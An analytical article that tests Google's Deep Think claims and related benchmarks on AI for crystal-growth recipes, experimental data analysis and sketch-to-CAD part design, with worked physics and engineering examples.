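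Extra heat conflicts with another goal of the field. A news item from AIP, the American Institute of Physics, lists growth below 400 °C among researchers' aims, because the later stages of chip manufacturing can't exceed that temperature. A recipe that produces large crystals at a much higher temperature may be excellent for laboratory samples but useless in those stages.

### What a model can add to a recipe

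A published recipe might call for 100 sccm of argon (standard cubic centimeters per minute) in a tube with an inner diameter of 50 mm, while the laboratory's tube measures 25 mm. The narrower tube has a quarter of the cross-section, so the gas would move four times as fast, at about 20 cm a minute instead of 5, before it heats up and expands. A model could restore the original speed by reducing the flow to 25 sccm. But if the powder evaporates as fast as before, its vapor mixes with a quarter of the gas and becomes four times as concentrated. More nuclei would form, so the model should also lower the powder's temperature or expose less of it.

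A student could do this reasoning too, but would have to repeat it for every difference between the two furnaces and for every promising paper.

A model can also draw on far more papers than a student has time to read. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Material Synthesis 2025 (MatSyn25) Dataset for 2D Materials*, used a language model to extract 163,240 synthesis processes from 85,160 papers. Only 12,317 of those processes had a clearly defined product and complete core steps.

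Even a recipe that looks complete may be impractical. The same paper's example for tungsten diselenide combines an argon flow of 50 sccm with a pressure of 10⁻³ Torr, about a millionth of atmospheric pressure. Maintaining both would take a pump that removes more than 600 liters of gas per second, far more than the simple pumps on most tube furnaces can handle. A model told which pump the laboratory has could catch this problem before the experiment starts.

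Published numbers can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues describe their method in unusual detail, but their main text gives the best concentration of the rhenium solution as about 0.75 moles per liter, and their methods section gives a range of 0.025 to 0.15. A misplaced decimal point would explain the difference. A model could detect the conflict by comparing the two passages, but if it copied the first figure, it would recommend a solution five times as concentrated as the top of the range.

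### What published recipes leave out

Missing details are a bigger obstacle than wrong ones. Correa and colleagues reviewed papers on growing MoS₂ by conventional CVD. Their search found 1,573 articles. They screened the abstracts, excluded papers that used other methods or material from elsewhere, and scored the remaining 475 against a weighted checklist of experimental details. Of these, 115 (24%) reached the passing score of 75%.

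| Detail | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Type of substrate | 82% |
| Growth temperature | 80% |
| Growth time | 68% |
| Gas flow rate | 68% |
| Mass of the powders | About 50% |
| Dimensions of the tube | 27% |
| Distance between the boats | 24% |
| Distance from powder to substrate | 16% |
| Dimensions of the boats | 2% |

To convert a flow rate from one tube to another, as in the example above, a model needs the tube diameter, which about one paper in four gives. It could guess the diameter from the usual sizes of laboratory furnaces, but it would then be adapting a partly made-up recipe. Even among the 115 papers that passed, only 39% gave the distance from powder to substrate.

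In their review, Correa and colleagues measured how well researchers report their experiments. They did not try to repeat any of the experiments, so their figures do not show how many of the recipes would fail in another laboratory. Few others have tested this. In a preliminary search, the team found 173 publications on the subject that mentioned reproducibility or statistical analysis, but only one of them comprehensively assessed the reproducibility of the growth process.

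A laboratory's own past runs can fill some of the gaps, because the tube, boats and distances stay the same between runs. Failed runs are useful too. If a furnace produced dense, tiny crystals at one setting, the model can use that result to suggest reducing the vapor supply from there, whatever the papers recommend. 孙 reports that Wang's team had found many published results to depend on particular equipment, modifications and habits, so it combined the literature with the conditions in its own laboratory.

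Crystal growers don't write down everything they know. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* acknowledges that AI models have much textbook knowledge but lack the craft that scientists develop through years of practice and failure. A student may know, for example, that the furnace runs 20 degrees hotter than its display, or that residue from last week's material still evaporates from the tube. If nobody gives the model this information, its recipe will be wrong, and the lab will find out only by running it in the furnace.

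After the run, somebody still has to establish what has grown. The survey *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats the quality of a proposal, its execution and the physical confirmation of the result as separate matters. In an example from the August paper by Schmidgall and colleagues, Co-Scientist designed a safe route to an MXene, one of a family of metal carbides and nitrides a few atoms thick. Wang studies these materials with a five-year grant, according to Duke Engineering's *Haozhe “Harry” Wang Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2025). The experiment produced a layered material with important similarities to the intended one, but the researchers say they need further experiments to confirm its atomic structure.

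### Autonomous growth at Oak Ridge

*First-ever autonomous material synthesis by pulsed laser deposition*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, summarizes an experiment there that connected all these steps to grow ultrathin films of tungsten diselenide. In pulsed laser deposition, a laser knocks material off a solid target, and the resulting plume settles on a substrate. Language models with access to the literature generate hypotheses, an automated system runs the experiments, and other AI models relate the measurements to the films' properties.

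This is a fuller experimental design than a single recipe. The system measures each film, so it can learn from bad ones, and it keeps a record of failures that others could use to calculate a success rate. The design also separates the hypothesis, its execution and the analysis, so if the films turn out badly, researchers can ask which of the three went wrong.

ORNL reports that exploration and synthesis were 10 to 100 times faster, but its short summary does not give a baseline. Much of the speedup could come from automation, since a machine can work through the night without a language model. The speedup also does not show whether the films were better than those an experienced grower would have made.

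### What would make the Duke claim checkable

Other laboratories would first need the recipe, including the dimensions and distances that most papers omit. To judge how much of the recipe came from Deep Think, they would also need to know what the Duke researchers told it about their equipment and earlier runs, and whether anyone changed its answer before loading the furnace.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each recipe a model proposes has a 20% chance of working, a laboratory that tries ten has an 89% chance of at least one success to report. The August paper states that its three materials grew at the first attempt, but Google's February announcement does not establish the number of attempts.

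Repeat runs would show whether the recipe works reliably. 孙 observes that the hard part of science is often making something a hundred times rather than once. A single success is weak evidence of reliability, since a recipe that works one time in five will sometimes work on the first try. Ten successes in ten runs would be much stronger evidence, because a recipe with a true success rate below 74% would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time.

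The film's quality has to be measured as well as its size. According to AIP, researchers are trying to reduce the density of defects from 10¹³ per square centimeter to a hundredth of that. A film 100 μm square would contain a billion defects at the higher density and ten million at the lower, and would meet Google's size target in either case. Wang's laboratory could provide some of this information with ATOMIC, which can distinguish single layers from thicker regions and find grain boundaries, with an accuracy of up to 99.4%. Finding individual missing atoms would take other instruments, such as an electron microscope.

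The evidence still lacks a comparison with an expert or a standard optimizer, a program that uses the results so far to choose each new set of experiments. Huang and colleagues used such a program without a language model. They began with 20 runs and added four rounds of 10, which covered less than 1.3% of the possible combinations of settings. In a week, the median score for branching rose from 1.36 to 1.61. People had chosen the five settings and their ranges before the program started.

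A language model's advantage should be greatest in the first few runs, when an optimizer has almost no data but the model can already take a sensible starting point from the literature. A fair test would give the model, an experienced grower and an optimizer the same furnace and the same number of runs, and compare their best films after one, five and 60 runs. The order of the runs would be random because residue builds up in the tube. If the model's first film matched what the optimizer needed 60 runs to reach, the model would have saved 59 runs, or only the time spent reading papers if the grower's first film was just as good.

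## Interpreting experimental data

In its February announcement, Google wrote that Deep Think enables "researchers to interpret complex data, and engineers to model physical systems through code". It gave no dataset, named no user and reported no measured result for either use. On its product page, Google DeepMind adds that the mode can help "evaluate experimental data", but none of the benchmarks listed there tests data analysis, not even CMT-Benchmark, which consists of problems in theoretical physics.

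### How a model analyzes data

The data might be a table of growth rates, a plot from a paper or a microscope image. A program can read the numbers in a table exactly, but the model has to estimate the values in a plot from its axes. If it mistakes a logarithmic axis for a linear one, nearly every value will be wrong.

The model then proposes a formula that could explain the numbers and writes a short program to fit it. The usual method, least squares, looks for the constants in the formula that minimize

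χ² = Σ (*yᵢ* − *f*(*xᵢ*))² / *σᵢ*²,

where *yᵢ* is a measured value, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the value the formula predicts, and *σᵢ* is the uncertainty of the measurement. Dividing by the uncertainty gives precise measurements more weight.

Next, the model examines the residuals, the differences between the measured and predicted values. With a suitable formula, they scatter around zero and are about as large as the uncertainties. If they are positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle, the data follow a curve that the formula doesn't capture, so the model should try another formula. Finally, it suggests a new measurement, ideally one for which the remaining explanations predict different results.

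Anyone with the data and the program can check the best-fitting constants and the residuals by running the calculation again. Rerunning it doesn't test the model's judgment in choosing the formula, discarding suspicious measurements, deciding whether a pattern in the residuals matters, or picking the next experiment.

*AutoXRD* (Wu and Sun, 2026) divides X-ray diffraction analysis between a language model, which plans the analysis, and established crystallography software, which does the fitting. X-ray diffraction reveals a crystal's structure from the peaks it produces when it scatters X-rays. For structured steps, the model must also predict the effect of its change, and fixed rules determine whether to accept the result. For example, if the model attributes misplaced peaks to a constant instrument error, it must predict how much correcting the error should reduce the displacement, and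 a better overall fit is not enough to confirm the explanation.

### A correct calculation and a wrong conclusion

Many growth rates follow the Arrhenius law,

*r* = *A* e^(−*E*/*RT*),

where *r* is the growth rate, *T* is the absolute temperature, *R* is the gas constant (8.314 J/mol·K) and *A* is a constant. The activation energy *E* measures the energy barrier that the process has to overcome. Suppose a film grows twice as fast at 1050 K as at 1000 K. Dividing one rate by the other removes *A* and gives

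ln(*r*₂/*r*₁) = (*E*/*R*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂),

so

*E* = 8.314 × ln 2 / (1/1000 − 1/1050) ≈ 121,000 J/mol,

or 121 kJ/mol. The fit is perfect, but only because a formula with two adjustable constants can match any two growth rates. The result is also less precise than it looks. If each growth rate has an independent uncertainty of 10%, the uncertainty in *E* is about 25 kJ/mol.

Now suppose the grower also increased the gas flow by 50% between the two runs, and that the growth rate is proportional to the flow because the gas carries the starting material. The extra flow alone would make the film grow 1.5 times as fast, so the temperature accounts for a factor of only 2/1.5, or about 1.33, and the activation energy is about 50 kJ/mol. If the flow had doubled, it would account for the whole increase, and the activation energy would be zero.

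The calculation that gave 121 kJ/mol contains no error, but it assumes that only the temperature changed. A laboratory that relied on this value would expect the growth rate to rise by 88% between 1050 K and 1100 K at constant flow. With the true value of 50 kJ/mol, the increase would be 30%.

More runs would not necessarily reveal the mistake. If the grower raised the flow every time the temperature went up, the points could still lie close to an Arrhenius curve with the wrong activation energy. Repeating the 1050 K run at the original flow would be a better test. The film will again grow twice as fast as at 1000 K if flow has no effect, but only 1.33 times as fast if growth is proportional to flow.

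A model given only temperatures and growth rates cannot discover the change in flow from the table, so it has to request information about what else differed between the runs. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 30 language models in 14 simulated research scenarios and found that correlations consistently misled them. They were weakest at reasoning about hidden mechanisms, including unrecorded factors such as the flow in this example.

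Models can also go wrong when they have the evidence they need. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, none of them Gemini, on simulated organisms with 20 genes and one hidden fault. Each model could turn genes up or down and observe the effects, then had to name the fault and propose a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly identified the fault in only 55% of them. This was possible because changing another gene can compensate for a fault without removing it.

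In sessions where an experiment could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, the models ran at least one such experiment 91% of the time. They named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions where they ran one. To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models complete records of experiments along with the two possible causes. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when the records included what each cause predicted, but only 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves. In the growth example, they would have to work out that the repeated run should give a factor of either 2 or 1.33.

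### Two studies of atomic layer deposition

Two 2026 studies tested AI agents on atomic layer deposition (ALD), which builds a film in repeated cycles. In each cycle, a gas called the precursor reacts with the surface until it has used up the available sites. The reactor then flushes out the excess and lets in a second gas, the coreactant, which prepares the surface for the next cycle. Both reactions stop by themselves, so longer doses eventually add no more material. The grower wants the shortest doses that still produce nearly the maximum growth per cycle.

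In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) had agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 look for these doses in a simulated reactor. The agents received a short explanation of ALD and the growth per cycle from each earlier experiment. They could set the two dose times but not the flushing times, which the prompt described as already optimized. After each round, they could request more experiments, declare the process optimized or conclude that it was not self-limiting.

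For the simplest processes, the simulator calculated the growth per cycle as

*g* = *g*₀ (1 − e^(−*k*₁*t*₁))(1 − e^(−*k*₂*t*₂)) / (1 − e^(−(*k*₁*t*₁ + *k*₂*t*₂))),

where *g*₀ is the maximum, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the dose times, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ describe how fast the two reactions proceed. In a fast process with *k*₁ = 5 and *k*₂ = 4 per second, doses of 0.2 seconds each produce 42% of the maximum, and doses of one second each produce 98%. The agents saw neither the formula nor its constants.

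Each agent made ten attempts at each of five processes from two starting points. Yanguas-Gil compared the growth at the chosen doses with the known maximum and counted the experiments. The table gives average results for two of the processes.

| Process | Starting doses | Share of maximum growth (o3 / GPT-5) | Experiments (o3 / GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reactions fast | 0.2 s each | 97% / 97% | 13 / 11 |
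| Both reactions fast | 2 s each | 99% / 99% | 9 / 5 |
| Both reactions slow | 0.2 s each | 92% / 86% | 26 / 18 |
| Both reactions slow | 2 s each | 99% / 99% | 10 / 8 |

Across all the processes, the median shortfall from the maximum was 2%, and the agents used about as many experiments as human experts need. But they were poor at judging their own success. In 199 of 200 attempts, they reported that they had optimized the process, including every attempt at the slow process for which GPT-5 averaged only 86% of the maximum. Their answers also varied considerably between attempts. In one set of ten attempts at a fast process, three ended with doses that the agent had never tried.

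The agents did worse when the process was not fully self-limiting. In this test, the simulator added a small amount of continuous growth during the precursor dose, so longer doses always produced a thicker film. The o3 agent recognized the problem in three of ten attempts when the extra growth was 3 ångströms (0.3 nanometers) a minute, in six at 4.8 ångströms, and in five at 6.

At the lowest rate, an extra second of dosing adds only 0.05 ångströms to the growth per cycle, which is normally about one ångström. An agent that tries only short doses can easily mistake this slight rise for a plateau. The successful attempts generally included longer doses. In one, the growth per cycle rose from 1.03 ångströms with a 0.8-second dose to 2.46 with a 15-second dose, and the agent correctly concluded that the process was probably not self-limiting. Yanguas-Gil attributes the failures to the agents'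 choice of experiments, since their reasoning about the data they had was largely sound.

For routine optimization of a self-limiting process, he sees no significant advantage in using language models over rule-based programs or conventional machine learning. Their distinctive strength is that they can respond to requests and hints in ordinary language. In one series of attempts without a starting dose, hints such as the precursor's expected vapor pressure reduced the average number of experiments from 21 to between 13 and 16.

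In the other study, Yanguas-Gil and four colleagues connected language models to the controls of a real ALD reactor. According to his review, *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026), the models saw which chemicals were connected to which channels, and sometimes a list of earlier experiments, and had to choose the channels and the number of cycles. The researchers scored each command from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct one, so the score did not depend on film quality.

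The nine models averaged 0.96 on requests that named the chemicals, such as "Grow ten cycles of TMA/water". They averaged 0.82 on 30 tasks that named only the product, such as alumina, and left the models to work out which chemicals would make it. On these 30 tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 0.96, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.84, and the much older GPT-3.5 scored 0.39. Models tended to fail on processes that are rare in the literature or have counterintuitive chemistry, such as using an oxidizing gas to grow a pure metal. These tasks test chemical knowledge and the ability to operate a reactor more than the ability to interpret data.

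### Gemini models on scientific data

Neither ALD study tested Deep Think. The closest evidence on data analysis comes from other Gemini systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the upgraded Deep Think runs on. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think on artificial datasets from five sciences. The researchers used hidden equations to generate the data and added noise and irrelevant columns. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate the correct answers.

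| Type of question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, open answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the measurements | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Test a claim statistically | 65.5% | 70.8% |
| Predict an unknown value | 53.8% | 63.8% |
| Look for patterns | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| Estimate the effect of an intervention | 43.5% | 59.8% |
| Explain the underlying process | 35.8% | 79.3% |

Gemini scored 56.9% overall on open questions, just behind GPT-5.4's 58.3%. It could summarize data very well but often failed to explain the process behind them. Its score on questions about that process more than doubled when it could choose from a list of answers, which a researcher with new data cannot provide. Shi and colleagues found that stronger models usually identified the right variables but still had trouble choosing an analysis, describing how the variables were related and drawing a valid conclusion.

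The main part of Wu and Sun's test consisted of 34 complete analyses of real X-ray and neutron diffraction patterns. They also set 100 shorter tasks, most with artificial data. The ten models averaged 53.7 out of 100 on the complete analyses and 61.9 on the shorter tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall score, 81.1. It also graded the scientific quality of the reports on the complete analyses, including its own, and these grades made up as much as 30% of the score on that part.

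Google's entry was Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting, so it probably used far less computation than Deep Think would have. It came last on the shorter tasks but fifth on the complete analyses. It scored 10 out of 100 on questions about what caused a pattern in the residuals, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100.

A fit with a smaller error is not always better. In one of the shorter tasks, a proposed fit had a lower overall error than the previous one but left a new peak unexplained. Such a peak can mean that the sample contains a second material. Nine of the ten models accepted the fit anyway. Explicit checks helped with decisions about whether to accept a result, raising the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, from 72.5 to 90.

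Google's Deep Research, a separate system from Deep Think despite the similar name, carries out multistep research tasks. *Deep Research in Physical Sciences* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 200 questions in physics and chemistry, some of which required reading figures or analyzing data. Deep Research answered 33.5% correctly, the best result among the existing systems tested. It scored only 17.1% on experimental design, which includes choosing a useful next measurement.

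Newer Gemini models have done better against their competitors. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a November test of data analysis for particle physics experiments, compares AI agents with a reference analysis by experts. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert score, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 31%. On one calibration task, six of its sessions beat the experts' analysis.

Results varied widely between sessions, even for the same model. On a task about the Higgs boson, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89% of the expert score in its best session but averaged 49%.

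## From a sketch or photograph to a 3D-printable part

Google's announcement includes two examples in which Deep Think helps make a physical object. In one, a user gives it a sketch. According to Google, Deep Think analyzes the drawing, models the "complex shape" and generates a file for a 3D printer. Google does not give the object's dimensions or the file format, and it reports no test of the printed object.

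The other example comes from Anupam Pathak, who leads research and development work on Google's devices. He previously ran Liftware, a company that made utensils for people with hand tremors. The announcement says only that Pathak tested Deep Think to speed up the design of physical components. According to a machine-written summary of Google's video, he modeled a turbine blade from text and reference images, and the work went about ten times faster. Neither the announcement nor Google DeepMind's product page mentions the blade or gives a speedup figure. Because Pathak works for Google, this is the company's own assessment of its product.

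Google had worked on turning sketches into prototypes before. *From sketches to prototype* (Kothawade and Malhi, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind and the designer Ross Lovegrove's studio adapted an image-generating model to Lovegrove's style. But a 3D printer needs a complete shape, including the sides that the model's pictures don't show.

### The steps from drawing to object

The table follows a sketch of an L-shaped shelf bracket through the usual steps and compares them with Google's description of its own demonstration.

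| Step | For the bracket | Google's description |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize the shape | Two flat legs meet at a right angle | Deep Think analyzes the drawing |
| Fill in what is missing | Choose a width and place the screw holes | Not mentioned |
| Write the geometry | Write a program or a mesh of triangles | Deep Think models the shape, by an unspecified method |
| Export a file | Save the surface, usually as an STL file | Deep Think generates a file in an unspecified format |
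| Slice | Cut the model into layers and plan the nozzle's path | Not mentioned |
| Print | Build the layers from melted plastic | 3D printing creates the object |

A separate program, the slicer, normally does the slicing. The plane of each layer crosses triangles on the model's surface, and each crossing is a short straight line. These lines should join into closed outlines that separate the solid parts of the layer from the empty ones. The slicer then plans the nozzle's path to fill the solid parts.

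### What one sketch leaves open

Suppose a user draws the bracket from the side, at full size, and writes "60 mm" next to the upright leg. By comparing the other lines with that leg, the model can estimate that the shelf leg is 40 mm long and that both legs are 4 mm thick. But if the pen lines are accurate only to within 1 mm, the thickness could be anywhere from 3 to 5 mm. The load a plate can carry in bending is proportional to the square of its thickness, so a 5 mm bracket could carry about 2.8 times as much as a 3 mm one.

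The drawing doesn't show some other dimensions at all. A bracket 15 mm wide looks the same from the side as one 50 mm wide. The screw holes aren't visible either, so the model has to decide how many to make, where to put them, how wide they should be and whether the screw heads need a recess.

A photograph may show more of the surface, but it does not establish the size. In a simple camera, an object of height *X* at distance *Z* forms an image of height

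*x* = *fX*/*Z*,

where *f* is the focal length. Doubling both *X* and *Z* leaves the image unchanged, so a large bracket far away looks just like a small one nearby. A bank card next to the bracket would settle the scale, because bank cards have a standard width of 85.6 mm. The back of the bracket would still be out of sight.

The model can guess what is missing or ask. Guessing gets riskier with more unknowns. If the bracket depends on five unknown dimensions and the model has an 80% chance of choosing an acceptable value for each, all five will be acceptable only about a third of the time. It makes sense to ask about dimensions that must match something else, such as the screws and the shelf, and to guess the rest, such as how much to round the corners. A list of the guesses would let the user correct them before printing. Google does not say whether Deep Think asked any questions about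 its sketch.

*Rethinking Human Intent-to-CAD* (Zhang, Li and Zhou, 2026) measured how much a written description adds to a sketch. Volunteers drew 100 parts by hand, and several models wrote a program for each part, either from the sketch alone or from the sketch and a full description with dimensions. The researchers compared the results with the original parts by intersection over union (IoU), the volume two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together. If a bracket should be 30 mm wide and the model makes it 40 mm wide but otherwise correct, the IoU is 30/40, or 75%.

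| Model | IoU, sketch alone | IoU, sketch and description |
|---|---|---|
| HiCAD, the researchers' own model | 43.3% | 73.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 8.1% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 9.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 18.8% |

The three general-purpose models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The difference between the columns is more informative, since even a model trained for this task gained 30 points from the description. However, a language model wrote the descriptions from the original programs and measurements, so they probably contain more exact dimensions than most people have in mind when they start to sketch.

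Additional views help too. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoLatentCAD*, trained a specialized model on computer-generated line drawings without dimensions. From a front view alone, it got 85.2% of the CAD commands right, and 34.6% of its programs failed to produce a valid solid. With front, right and top views, it got 89.0% right, and 26.2% failed. The failure rate rose to 39.8% on 1,000 sets of three views that people with CAD training drew by hand. A tiny numerical error can cause a failure. If the last line of an outline stops just short of the first, the outline encloses no area, and the CAD software cannot turn it into a solid.

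### Programs and meshes

Many of the models in these tests write their geometry in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD. Two lines are enough for a bracket without screw holes:

```
corners = [(0, 0), (40, 0), (40, 4), (4, 4), (4, 60), (0, 60)]
bracket = cq.Workplane("XZ").polyline(corners).close().extrude(30)
```

The first line lists the corners of the L, which the model can estimate from the sketch. The second line joins them into an outline and extends it sideways by 30 mm, a guess because the sketch does not show the width. To make the bracket wider, the user or the model only has to change that number.

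An STL file describes only the surface of a part. The plain bracket becomes 20 triangles, four for each L-shaped side and two for each of the six rectangular faces. The file has no entry for width or thickness, so anyone who wants to change them has to move the corners of the triangles. It also has no reliable record of units. If a program saves the 60 mm leg as 2.36 inches and the slicer reads the number as millimeters, the printed leg will be only 2.36 mm long.

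Triangles can reproduce flat faces exactly, but they can only approximate curves. A circle of radius *r* becomes a polygon with *n* straight sides. If the polygon's corners lie on the circle, the middle of each side misses it by

*r*(1 − cos(π/*n*)).

For a radius of 10 mm and 32 sides, the error is 10 × (1 − cos 5.625°), or about 0.05 mm. With 16 sides it is 0.19 mm, and with 64 it is 0.012 mm, so doubling the number of sides cuts the error to about a quarter. Larger circles need more sides for the same accuracy. At a radius of 100 mm, it takes 100 sides to keep the error below 0.05 mm.

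In a hole, the straight sides cut into the opening. A 20 mm hole with 32 sides measures only 19.90 mm between opposite sides, so a 20 mm rod would not fit even if the printer were perfect. Ordinary printers usually introduce larger errors than this, and a finer mesh does not reduce those errors.

### When the file prints but the part fails

A slicer needs a closed surface, in which every edge belongs to exactly two triangles. The 20 triangles of the plain bracket have 60 sides, which pair up into 30 edges. If one triangle is missing, three edges belong to only one triangle each. Some layers then have gaps in their outlines, and the slicer may fill the wrong area or leave a hole.

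The same counts can reveal a missing screw hole. For a solid with one closed surface and *h* holes through it,

corners − edges + triangles = 2 − 2*h*.

The plain bracket gives 12 − 30 + 20 = 2, which means it has no holes, and a bracket with two screw holes should give −2. This check cannot detect holes that are in the wrong place or too narrow for the screws.

Models can learn to produce closed surfaces without getting the shape right. In *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026), models worked on 97 design problems, and a vision model criticized pictures of their parts so the models could revise the designs. The leading model's meshes were all closed, but the system still had trouble with cylinders and similar round shapes.

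The printer also limits which shapes can be made. A typical nozzle lays down a line of plastic about 0.4 mm wide, so the slicer may omit a wall 0.2 mm thick. Each line also needs support from the layer below. If a surface leans outward at an angle θ from the vertical, each layer of thickness *t* extends *t* tan θ beyond the one below. With 0.2 mm layers and a 45° lean, the overhang is 0.2 mm, so half of a 0.4 mm line still has plastic underneath. At about 63°, the overhang reaches 0.4 mm and the line has nothing underneath, so the user normally has to print a temporary support.

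A bracket that prints without visible flaws may still not fit. A 4 mm screw would pass through a 4.1 mm hole in the computer model, but if the printer makes holes 0.2 mm too narrow, the real hole measures 3.9 mm and the screw jams. Designing the hole at 4.5 mm leaves enough room for the error.

The bracket's strength depends partly on how the user places it in the printer, even though its shape stays the same. If it stands upright, the layers run across the vertical leg, and a heavy shelf can pull them apart near the corner. If it lies on its side, every layer contains the whole L, so the plastic can run around the corner without a break.

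*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) measured how often models satisfy basic engineering requirements. These included the dimensions and features given in the task, walls at least 1 mm thick, and holes at least 2 mm wide and no deeper than eight times their width. Eight models each wrote programs for 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, but only 432 of those (42%) also met the requirements.

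Some faults appear only when someone changes a dimension, so a user who prints a part only at its original size might never notice them. In one generated part, changing the radius of a flange also altered a cone and the circle of bolt holes. At the smallest radius, the simulated stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference design.

Designing for a printer can also make a part much heavier than its load requires. In an unrelated project, MIT researchers designed a 2.3-meter concrete bridge with software that accounted for the printer's thick nozzle, limited turning and need to print in one continuous motion. The bridge weighed about 900 pounds and held more than 2,000 pounds without measurable bending, according to *MIT's 3D-Printed Concrete Bridge*. Hajin Kim-Tackowiak, one of the researchers, said the printer's limits alone would determine the design for any load up to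 200,000 pounds.

### What a turbine blade has to withstand

A blade's shape is harder to judge than a bracket's, and the right shape depends on the turbine. Google does not specify in its written material what kind of turbine Pathak had in mind.

When a small wind turbine turns in a wind of 8 m/s, a point near the hub that also moves at 8 m/s meets the air at 45° to the plane in which the blade turns. The tip moves at 48 m/s and meets the air at about 9° (the angle whose tangent is 8/48). The blade therefore has to twist by about 36° along its length. A photograph from the front shows little of this twist, so a model that relied on the outline could produce a blade that looks right but works badly.

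A spinning blade also pulls on its own root. If its cross-section is the same all the way along, the resulting stress at the root is

σ = ½ρ(*v*₁² − *v*₀²),

where ρ is the density of the material, *v*₁ is the speed of the tip and *v*₀ is the speed of the root. The cross-section does not appear in the formula because a thicker blade is also heavier. Thickening the whole blade therefore doesn't reduce this stress.

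For a plastic with a density of 1,250 kg/m³, the stress in the wind turbine blade is about 1.4 megapascals, which is harmless. In a gas turbine that makes 10,000 revolutions a minute, with blades extending from 25 to 35 cm from the axis, the stress in the same plastic would be 41 megapascals, close to the breaking point of common printing plastics. Heat would destroy the blades in any case, because PLA, one of the most popular of these plastics, softens at about 60 °C, and the gas in such a turbine can exceed 1,000 °C.

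A plastic blade can still be a useful prototype, for example to check whether it fits its mount. An engineer would have to simulate or measure the airflow, stress and heat to find out whether it would work as a blade. Google has published no such results for Pathak's design.

CAD benchmarks rarely go this far either. *CAD-bench* includes screw threads and gear trains among its 17 tasks and simulates how parts move, but treats them as perfectly rigid. CADEngBench calculates stresses under simple loads but does not cover airflow or heat.

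### How well models generate CAD

IoU is a common measure in these tests, but it can stay high despite serious errors. Without its two 4.5 mm screw holes, the bracket would still have an IoU of about 0.99, because the holes account for only 1% of its volume.

*BenchCAD* (2026) contains 17,900 CAD programs from 106 families of industrial parts. One task is to write a program from pictures of a part. *CADENA* (2026) reports an average IoU of 0.706 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best general-purpose model, and 0.910 for its own specialized model. In another group of general-purpose models, up to 96.5% of the programs ran, but the average IoU stayed below 0.36. In a blog post also titled *BenchCAD* (2026), one of the benchmark's developers writes that models usually got the outline roughly right but lost threads, rounded edges and the slight tapers that molded parts need.

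Models do much better when a drawing states the dimensions. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, tested 13 combinations of a model and agent software on 40 engineering drawings and 60 written tasks. Each part got a score *g* for its geometry and a score *s* for its dimensions, which the researchers combined as

2*gs*/(*g* + *s*).

A part must score well on both dimensions and geometry to get a high result. One model got every dimension of a connector right (*s* = 1), but its geometry score was only 0.265, so its result was 0.419. In the geometry score, a part gets no credit for volume if the error is 1% or more.

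On the drawings, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 84.7%, up from 62.6% for its predecessor, Opus 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a faster and lighter model than those Deep Think runs on, averaged 17.5% with Google's Antigravity software and 31.1% with another agent. When systems built parts from written descriptions, the best average was 55.5%. Nine of the 13 systems scored zero on a description that specified 86 dimensions of a plate with triangular openings. The drawings and descriptions covered different parts, so these scores do not prove that drawings are easier. The drawings also had far more information than a quick sketch. Chen and colleagues caution that their checks do not certify a part for manufacture.

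The closest evidence on Deep Think is about Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng et al., 2026) asked models to design 106 multi-component objects, such as chairs and tables, from a written specification and a list of the connections between components.

| Check | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs and exports a model | 65.1% | 99.1% |
| The components are valid solids and do not overlap | 56.6% | 89.6% |
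| The design has the structures its use requires | 47.2% | 86.8% |
| Overall success | 22.6% | 57.6% |

A vision model did the third check from drawings, so nobody has shown that the chairs would hold a person. Even so, fewer than a quarter of Gemini's designs succeeded overall.

Deep Think might do better than this, because several attempts at a part can help. *Ortho2CAD* (2026) reports that with repeated passes, GPT-5.5 produced valid programs for every drawing in four test sets, and leading models produced shapes closer to the originals. The size of the gain for Deep Think is unknown, since Google DeepMind's product page lists no CAD benchmark.

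Designers rarely get a part right the first time, so a model also has to be able to change an existing one. The evidence on this conflicts. In CADEngBench, there were 1,071 cases in which a model could edit a part but not build it from scratch, and only 231 of the reverse. BenchCAD's developer, however, names editing as the models' weakest skill. BenchCAD gives no credit for returning the old part unchanged. It compares the old and edited parts with the target and calculates

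(IoU of edited part − IoU of old part) / (1 − IoU of old part).

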